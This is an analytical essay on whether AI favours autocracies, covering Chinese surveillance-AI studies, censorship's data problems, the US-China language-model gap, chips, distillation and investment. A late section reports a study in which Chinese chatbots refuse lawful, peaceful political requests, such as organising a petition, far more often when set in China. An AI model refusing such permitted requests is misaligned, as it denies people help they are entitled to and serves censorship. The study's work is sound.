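In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go comes from China, and many East Asians still consider it their own. A year later AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China, and the authorities stopped Chinese websites from streaming the match live. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, think the first match set off a surge of Chinese interest in AI and led to a large government programme. They quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who compared the "artificial intelligence fever" to America's reaction to Sputnik.

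In July 2017, China's State Council published *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which set the goals of keeping pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, making major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and leading the world by 2030. It also anticipated AI that would detect changes in the public mood and help officials maintain social stability. The plan was only partly responsible for what followed, because Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

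The Soviet Union had also set ambitious technological goals and met some of them, but the argument that AI might benefit autocracies because they are autocratic was new in 2018.

### Data, control and prosperity

Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) provided part of that argument. In deep learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following a programmer's rules, and it usually improves as it gets more examples. Lee thought that researchers had already made the big discoveries, so success would now depend on applying them. He expected a competent engineer with a lot of data to beat a brilliant one with little, and China had a lot of data because hundreds of millions of people used their phones to pay for meals, taxis and shared bicycles. But a democratic China would have had this advantage too, because it came from a huge population with a taste for mobile payments.

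Nicholas Wright, a British neurologist who studies AI and politics, made the connection with autocracy in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (Wright, 2018). He thought AI would let governments combine control with prosperity and so escape the king's dilemma. A state that can watch everyone closely can block political discussion and still give engineers and businesses the information they need. In a later white paper for the US military, Wright (2019) described the growth claim as a belief about "big, industrially sophisticated countries", which sensibly excludes Singapore.

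The historian Yuval Noah Harari went further in *The Atlantic* that autumn. He argued that the Soviet Union fell behind because nobody could process so much information in one place, but that computers now can, and they learn more when the data is all together. He concluded that the urge to centralise, once the main handicap of authoritarian regimes, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century" (quoted in Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*).

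One of Harari's examples was a government that orders all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records, and so gets ahead in medicine. The worry is reasonable, but Britain has built one of the world's most useful genetic databases, UK Biobank, with half a million volunteers. The power to compel people helps only when a government can't get enough data by asking or paying for it.

### Protests and police contracts

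These were predictions, and in 2018 there was little evidence for any of them. The most careful test since then is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). (David Yang, whose account of the commitment and information problems appears earlier, is a co-author.) *AI-tocracy* examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese state suppress protest, and whether the state's efforts to do so help Chinese AI firms.

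The researchers took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They picked out the contracts that went to China's 7,837 facial-recognition firms, including 28,023 from the police and other public security bodies. One contract, from a city police department in Heilongjiang, was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province. They measured innovation by counting new software products, which Chinese firms have to register with a ministry.

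Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Some 18 extra incidents in a prefecture (usually a city and the area around it) were followed by roughly 0.7 extra police contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. In statistical terms, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest went with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in contracts. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and jumped just after it. The police also bought more cameras.

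A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an instrument, a source of chance variation in unrest that shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, such as thunder, combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. When the weather made unrest more likely, police purchases still rose in the next quarter. The estimated effect was larger than before, at up to 0.38 standard deviations. But the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the effect is probably nearer to the original 0.2.

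Showing that the technology works is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by looking at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and found that it had less effect where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally produce four extra incidents would produce three. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference.

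The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost no reduction to about a half. The incidents also come from news reports, which police may suppress more effectively as they get better at stopping protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more sensitive than others.

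### What the firms gained

The study's more surprising finding is that police contracts led firms to innovate more. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first government contract came from the police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers and three or four for government. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

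They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though exports were rare. The researchers found only 176 export deals among the 7,837 firms, and just 1% of the firms with these police contracts had exported anything.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether any government contract would have helped as much by comparing these firms with others that won contracts from civilian agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The firms with police contracts made almost 10 more products than the others. The difference fell to about four, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers adjusted for firm size and contract value. They think this adjustment goes too far, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. That is fair, but it means that some of the benefit may come from police departments paying more.

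Police contracts signed after quarters with little unrest also seem to have increased firms' output of commercial software, though perhaps by a little less. This suggests that a firm gains from selling to the police whether or not they are worried about protests. A democracy that bought as much facial recognition might get similar results. Beraja and colleagues mention the internet, which grew out of American military research, as a similar case. China differs mainly in that its rulers want more of this technology and few people can object.

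*AI-tocracy* doesn't claim to explain China's rise. It describes most of the new products as small inventions that don't move the technological frontier very far. It also doesn't consider AI the main source of China's political stability, or repression the main source of its progress in AI. Because it covers only facial-recognition firms, it can't show whether the boom drew engineers and money away from other fields. Beraja said in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the results don't contradict the evidence that democracy helps growth. They identify one way an autocracy can grow more than it otherwise would.

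Even so, this counts against the strongest version of the frontier claim. Chinese firms took the top four places in a US government test of facial-recognition accuracy. As with batteries, much of the basic science came from elsewhere, but Chinese firms led in making it work, helped by China's system of political control.

### Surveillance data as a subsidy

Part of the explanation is that firms can use the same data twice. To recognise faces reliably, software needs video of a great many people from different angles, and the Chinese police have more of it than any private company. A firm that works for them gets access to that video as well as money. It can train an algorithm on the video and then use the algorithm in a product for shops. Unlike an engineer's time, the algorithm can serve both customers at once.

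Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested this by comparing firms that had won police contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras per person with firms that had won them in prefectures with few. Over three years, the firms with access to more video made 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2%, and 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%. Adjusting for contract value and local wealth made little difference.

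The extra data was probably not the main benefit of a contract, however. Firms in prefectures with few cameras also made nearly six more commercial products within three years of winning one, so the additional video accounts for only about a quarter of the total gain in the places with many cameras. (Police with few cameras still have some video to share, so the true contribution of data could be larger.)

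Other governments also have valuable data, such as satellite images and the records of Britain's National Health Service, and can share it with companies if voters and courts allow it. But *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the study, warned that a surveillance state's purchases can promote growth while also distorting innovation and infringing civil liberties.

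Karpa and colleagues weighed this subsidy against the effects of censorship and surveillance, which they argued make researchers less creative and less free to choose their own questions. In 2021 China was already publishing more papers on AI than the United States, but in leading scientific journals it was only about level with Germany or Britain. Journal counts are a poor measure of quality, though, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Karpa and colleagues concluded that the United States might keep its lead if the next advances came from new ideas, and that China might overtake it if they came from larger datasets.

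The development of modern language models fits neither case very well. These models depend on both a new idea, the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017, and enormous datasets. But most of that data is text from the public internet, which developers can collect without a surveillance state.

### Frightened people make bad data

Harari's argument is also weak because a ruler can centralise only the information that people are willing to reveal. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made this objection in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. If officials still falsify their figures, an algorithm trained on those figures will give false answers. Journalists and opponents can point out that a system is biased in a democracy, but fewer people dare to in an autocracy, so the mistakes can compound. Farrell later admitted that the article offered plausible claims more than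 proof.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, found in experiments that censorship software became less accurate as repression increased. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company uses to judge political sensitivity. Decades of censorship have taught people what not to write, so software trained on their posts has few examples of the dissent it is supposed to catch. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). He found that the loss of accuracy was greatest in a crisis, when people start to say what they really think.

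Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, because they had the same gaps. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter did help, so an autocracy's censors can learn from the free speech of people outside it. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law is more hopeful. He replies that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that foreign posts don't contain, and that studies have found outside data can't fully make up for the gaps. Both accounts can be true if foreign posts solve only part of the problem.

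In practice the censors are often fast. In September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user whose joke to a colleague about immortality never arrived. No censor could have had many examples of that joke beforehand, but blocking it was easy once someone had identified the subject. Human reviewers still decide the unclear cases, and Law thinks it is uncertain whether AI has made the system cheaper. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

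### Recognising a face and predicting a rebel

Bad data matters less for facial recognition, because people can lie about what they believe but can do little to disguise their faces, short of wearing a mask. Eddie Yang's results and those of *AI-tocracy* concern different tasks, so they don't contradict each other.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that AI is good at finding a person whom the police already suspect, and at filtering messages with predictable wording. They doubt that it can search a whole population for people who might become dangerous. Suppose 10 people in a million are real threats and a system is right 99% of the time. It will probably catch all 10, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in every thousand people it flags will be a threat. If the police raise the threshold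 to reduce false alarms, they will miss some of the real threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in calling a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, a population of one million would produce about 10 false alarms, and the police could investigate them all. False alarms are a problem only because predictions about people's intentions are nowhere near that accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian give better reasons to think the predictions will stay inaccurate: people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials adjust the figures to suit their superiors. A ruler may also care less about false alarms than they suppose, since some autocrats are willing to harass 10,000 people to catch 10.

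False alarms and abuse can still do harm. During the pandemic, a Chinese phone app gave everyone a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine a person to home. In 2022 officials in Henan province turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. The case became a national scandal and the officials responsible were punished. The technology had worked, but it had given local officials a new way to hide their problems from Beijing, another instance of the information problem.

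That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the COVID controls. Surveillance didn't prevent the protests, and the government soon dropped most of the controls, though the police later detained some participants. In Iran, the state installed cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but protesters still filled the streets in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by shooting people, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The protests studied in *AI-tocracy* were mostly much smaller. Facial recognition may well discourage ordinary local protests but be of little use once very large numbers of people decide to take the risk together.

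Other governments still want surveillance AI. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that China exports much more of it than any other country, and that China's lead is larger here than in other frontier technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home. Their institutions also tend to deteriorate around the same time, but a government becoming more repressive would probably buy more surveillance equipment, so the purchases may be a result of the deterioration as much as a cause.

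### Does the result carry over to language models?

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, and video from street cameras is almost useless for this. Much of the text that matters most is in English, as were about 93% of the words OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That text is also public, so Chinese companies can download the same web pages as American ones. Exclusive access to police data, the most specific mechanism in this research, therefore has little to do with the AI systems that now matter most.

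Censorship may even reduce the amount of good text in an autocracy's own language. It affects other countries too, because models learn from text written all over the world. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that censorship and propaganda can influence the output of AI built in democracies, and that data from democracies helps AI built in autocracies.

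Some of the argument also applies to language models. A government can be a large and reliable customer for them, as it can for cameras, and firms that it needs have less reason to fear that it will turn on them. Private data could become more important again in robotics or medicine, where the public internet has less useful data. There, a state that can order hospitals and factories to share their records might have an advantage, although a rich democracy could pay for many of the same records.

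Language models may also make censorship easier. The software Eddie Yang tested had to learn to recognise dissent from a limited set of posts. Language models are trained on a great deal of uncensored writing, including Chinese writing from abroad, so they should be better at recognising complaints in unfamiliar words. But a ruler can't use them to learn what people think if people never write it down or say it where the state can hear. These models might therefore make an autocrat much better at silencing people without making him much better informed.

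The largest difference is computing power. A facial-recognition firm with the right video can train a good system fairly cheaply, whereas the most capable language models need many thousands of specialised chips. Any rich government can help pay for these chips, whatever its political system, but surveillance of its citizens doesn't supply them as it does video. Since 2022, American export controls have also made the best chips difficult for Chinese firms to buy.

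## Chinese language models and the American lead since 2022

The American government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Some experts then put the United States three years or more ahead, as Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models were years behind American ones, not months. They said that Chinese labs relied on ideas published by foreign researchers, that censorship made chatbots harder to build and release, and that the chip controls would make catching up even harder. They wanted to reassure Americans that regulating AI at home wouldn't hand the lead to China. All three obstacles still exist, but Chinese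 companies have come much closer to catching up than the essay led readers to expect.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company, released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. R1 came close to o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and it was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value on the news.

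DeepSeek's low reported training cost was one reason for investors' alarm. The company said that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Nvidia had designed the chips, called H800s, to stay just within the 2022 export limits, and Washington banned their sale to China in 2023.

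Other Chinese companies soon caught up with DeepSeek. In November 2025, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. It still trailed the leading American models and was only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese firms were reaching the same level.

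Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley in July 2026. It ranked third in the world on a leading index of model ability, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. For two months Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models, and some people in China asked whether the country had fallen behind again. In late October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within three points of the best American model on the same index.

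### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. It measures the gap between the two countries as the time a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score. In its data, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

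For the spring of 2026 the most careful estimate is by CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. Its method resembles the marking of a school exam in which some questions are harder than others. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

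DeepSeek's own tests put the same model level with American models that were only two months old. Developers naturally report the tests on which they do well, and questions from public tests can end up in the training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included two that weren't public, so its figure is more credible. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that an independent index shows the gap holding roughly steady, while CAISI's chart shows it widening.

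A much smaller number appeared in the same season. Stanford University's *AI Index* found that the best American model in March 2026 led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. The figure comes from a website, Arena, where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A lead of 2.7% puts ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 at about 1,464, or 39 points lower. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, so the leader's chance of winning a vote is

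1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Voters would therefore prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage lead is almost meaningless because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6%, but the American model would still win 56% of the votes. The lead had also grown since February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed o1 by 0.4%, or about six points, which means voters would have preferred o1 barely more than half the time. Votes also measure what people like in an answer, and few voters will notice which model is better at finding a flaw in a large program.

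The percentages from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, have a similar weakness. Their direction is informative, but the size of the gap depends on how hard the tests are. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the firm's analysts put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. CAISI's results show how much the test matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a relative gap of 3%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%, a relative gap of 44%.

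Hacking tests also show a larger gap on harder tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, four to seven months behind on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was longer on tasks with many steps. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese labs, but the measurements are the institute's.

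When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20. The evaluation was small and preliminary, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Still, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index but was well behind on one of the abilities that governments care about most.

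The most recent reading comes from that index, which averages ten tests of office work, coding, scientific reasoning and other skills. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model a score of 55. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on release day that this was three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two above GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December the model trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. The gap probably widened because newer American models had come out. The same article reports that, on a different index, Kimi took 93 days to match a closed American model.

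A week earlier, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, had warned that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying. This is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict a smaller gap today.

| Source | Period | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Best models of each country, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
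| Stanford, in Caixin | March 2026 | Votes on pairs of answers | 2.7%, or 56% of votes |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to about May 2026 | Open-weight against closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Clark | July 2026 | Open-weight against closed models, narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | Benchmark scores | about 3% |
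| Willison | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, ten tests | 3 points |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Possible future gap | up to 9 months |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis index | 11 to 12 points |

The estimates in months are easier to interpret than the percentages, and most of those for 2026 fall between four and eight months. The lead has grown and shrunk with each release, so people can support almost any argument by choosing which month to quote. A lag in months measures how long ago American companies passed the level that Chinese models have now reached. If progress speeds up, a steady lag of six months means a growing difference in what the models can do. These tests also can't cover models that companies have built but not released.

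Toner, Xiao and Ding were therefore right that China would stay behind, but too confident about how far. No Chinese company has taken and held the overall lead in language models, so the necessity version of the frontier claim has held up so far, although the American lead is only a few months.

### Chips

China's labs could trail for many reasons unrelated to censorship or one-party rule, most obviously a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its more speculative estimates for American models are 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, or roughly 16 and 120 times as many. Yet Grok 4 scored only about two points more than Kimi on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 about five.

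Chinese engineers are clearly good at getting results from limited hardware. But Moonshot released Kimi four months after Grok 4 and three months after GPT-5, and a lab that follows others can skip many of the experiments that failed for them. This is the advantage of catch-up growth, so Kimi is weak evidence of how Moonshot would do if it had nobody to follow.

It is hard to say how much of the shortage comes from export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. But the controls have had gaps from the start. Nvidia sold slightly weaker chips that met the rules, Chinese firms rented computers in other countries, and smugglers brought in banned chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much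 better chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers.

The effect of the controls on the American lead is hard to judge, because nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have done with all the chips they wanted. The lead shrank while the controls were in force, which critics often cite as proof that they failed. However, the controls could have delayed China by a year and still left the gap narrower than in 2022. They may also have encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained a model called LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and that the model reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Chinese chips are still harder to use, since different makers rely on different software. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that developers lose time adapting their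 models to each maker's chips.

If export controls explain most of China's lag, the lag is weak evidence for the frontier claim, because foreign governments imposed it. A liberal can reply that the controls work only because democracies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia is American, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan. That is a fair point about the past few decades, but TSMC grew out of a research institute that Taiwan's authoritarian government founded, so its success isn't entirely due to democracy.

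### Money and people

American companies also have far more money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times as much as in China, Caixin reports, citing the *AI Index*. Chinese AI therefore received about $12.4 billion. Chinese state investment funds also put $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023, or nearly $8 billion a year on average. If they kept up that rate in 2025, American private investment would still have been about 14 times China's private and state investment combined.

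These figures exaggerate the difference in some ways, because they mostly count investors buying stakes in companies and leave out what large firms spend on their own projects. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, over $50 billion, on computing and AI in three years, and DeepSeek was funded by profits from its founder's hedge fund. But Google and Microsoft also spend heavily on their own projects, so China would probably still be well behind in a full count.

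Institutions also partly explain the difference in AI investment between America and China. The commitment problem makes investors warier in China, and the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 gave them another reason to worry just before ChatGPT came out. But secure property rights can't explain the whole difference, because investors in Germany and Japan have them too and put far less into AI than Americans do. America also has a large, rich market, the world's reserve currency, and technology companies that were already earning hundreds of billions of dollars.

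The American lead depends on skilled researchers as much as on money, and many of those researchers were educated in China. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some moved to America for the salaries and laboratories and others for the freedom, but these figures don't show how many came for each reason.

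This advantage is shrinking. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Caixin. China's share of the 100 most cited AI papers rose from 33% in 2021 to 41% in 2024. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. This should worry liberals who credit American openness with the lead, since a democracy can keep out foreign talent and still hold elections.

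### Copying and inventing

American officials think Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones partly by copying them through distillation. A developer asks a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

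According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor hacking results lend some support to the accusation. One possible reason is that a model trained to copy another learns least about tasks the original refuses to do, and American companies make their public models refuse much hacking work. But Moonshot may instead have put little effort into hacking because few customers want it, and we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

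Moonshot says that K3 improved because of changes to its design. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) adds that K3.1 Pro was better still, even though Anthropic and others had by then strengthened their defences against copying. He calls this the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. The example refutes that idea, but it doesn't show that distillation contributed little, because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier, and defences rarely stop everyone.

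American developers also learn from Chinese work. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, which helped researchers everywhere, and The Decoder reports that the American company Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese one. If developers in every country learn from each other, no country can stay far ahead for long, and a short lag is weaker evidence about any country's institutions.

If leading means inventing first, America still leads, since the transformer, the chatbot and the reasoning model all appeared there. Two prominent Chinese experts whom China Daily quotes, Yu and the Tsinghua University professor Tang Jie, say that China still trails in original research. In making good models cheap, Chinese companies have done better. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared them, though the range ran from 53% cheaper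 to 41% dearer. In the month to early October, its successor, V4.1 Flash, was the most used model on OpenRouter. (Large companies often buy directly from the developer, so OpenRouter's customers aren't typical.)

This resembles China's record in batteries, except that American companies can still charge more for the best models because customers will pay for the extra ability. Moonshot's prices have risen as it has got closer to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per word as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

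### State projects or private companies?

Unlike the Soviet Union's Sputnik, most of China's language models did not begin as state projects. DeepSeek started as a side project at a hedge fund. Moonshot's founder studied at Tsinghua and took his doctorate in America. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University, and Xiaomi, another model developer, makes phones. Gul contrasts the dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models with the American frontier, where he thinks the contest is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

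Having so many competitors makes China less likely to fall behind because of a mistake by one firm or official. It also reduces the information problem, since no ministry had to guess in 2023 that a hedge fund would produce the country's best model. At the time, officials favoured much larger companies such as Baidu.

The Chinese state still matters because it pays for the universities that train the engineers, subsidises computing, and can stop a company from releasing a product. City governments, including Hangzhou's and Chengdu's, have also invested in Z.ai. But America's government pays for basic research too, and few people would call OpenAI a state project for that reason. The closest description is probably Lind's smart authoritarianism, in which private firms compete under a Party that keeps the power to intervene. This arrangement is evidence that technology needs competition and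 some openness, but also evidence against the view that it needs elections.

Success that depends on the state not interfering could also be fragile. AI has become much more important to China's leaders since 2023. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten the country's political and ideological security. If the leadership comes to treat AI companies as it once treated tutoring companies, the commitment problem will return.

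### What censorship does to the models

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to exclude content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Toner, Xiao and Ding expected such rules to slow Chinese developers. The rules have changed how the models behave.

The best evidence is *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. They gave the requests to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and to American and small open-weight models.

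When asked in English, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country and 28.5% about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the difference.

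The models also refused to help people organise more often than they refused to help them express an opinion. They refused 59.7% of requests that involved mobilising others and 32.6% of those that didn't. Even for people who supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6% to 53.7% when the request involved mobilising others. China's human censors also give priority to stopping people from organising, as the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues found in 2013, because a crowd that can gather to praise the government could later gather for another cause.

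But the models are worse than the censors at separating criticism from calls to action. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without calling for action, although the state often tolerates such criticism online. Three of the four models could tell the two apart when asked, classifying such criticism correctly 95.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because answering a request they should have refused could have serious consequences for them. If people take more of their complaints to chatbots, the leadership could lose some of the information it hoped to gain by tolerating some criticism.

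When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, outright refusals depended much less on whether the request concerned China. This is partly because the models gave evasive answers in 23% of cases, compared with about 2% in English. Counting only refusals therefore underestimates censorship in the language most Chinese people use.

The study can't show whether regulation, training data or the companies' own caution caused the pattern. In a broader comparison of how often models refuse political and other harmful requests, the difference between Chinese models and others could easily have been chance. The pattern also isn't unique to Chinese models. American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy, possibly because organising in Beijing is dangerous or because of something in their training.

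Censorship doesn't seem to have made Chinese models much worse at mathematics or programming. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closest to the American frontier in mathematics. It's weaker at coding and abstract puzzles, but these have little to do with politics. A company can add refusals late in training, after the model has learned from a great deal of uncensored foreign text. Censorship may still make models worse at history and social science, or put off foreign customers who distrust it. In September 2025 CAISI listed censorship among the risks of using DeepSeek's models. But it has limited general ability far less than the 2023 forecast suggested.

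### The Gulf monarchies and the other democracies

With only America and China to compare, any difference between them could explain the gap. Including other countries makes it easier to see what political systems contribute.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are at least as autocratic as China by some measures, and they have plenty of money and cheap energy. In 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, which briefly topped a popular ranking of open-weight models but soon fell behind. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and the technology group G42 introduced K2 Think, a reasoning model made by further training Alibaba's Qwen.

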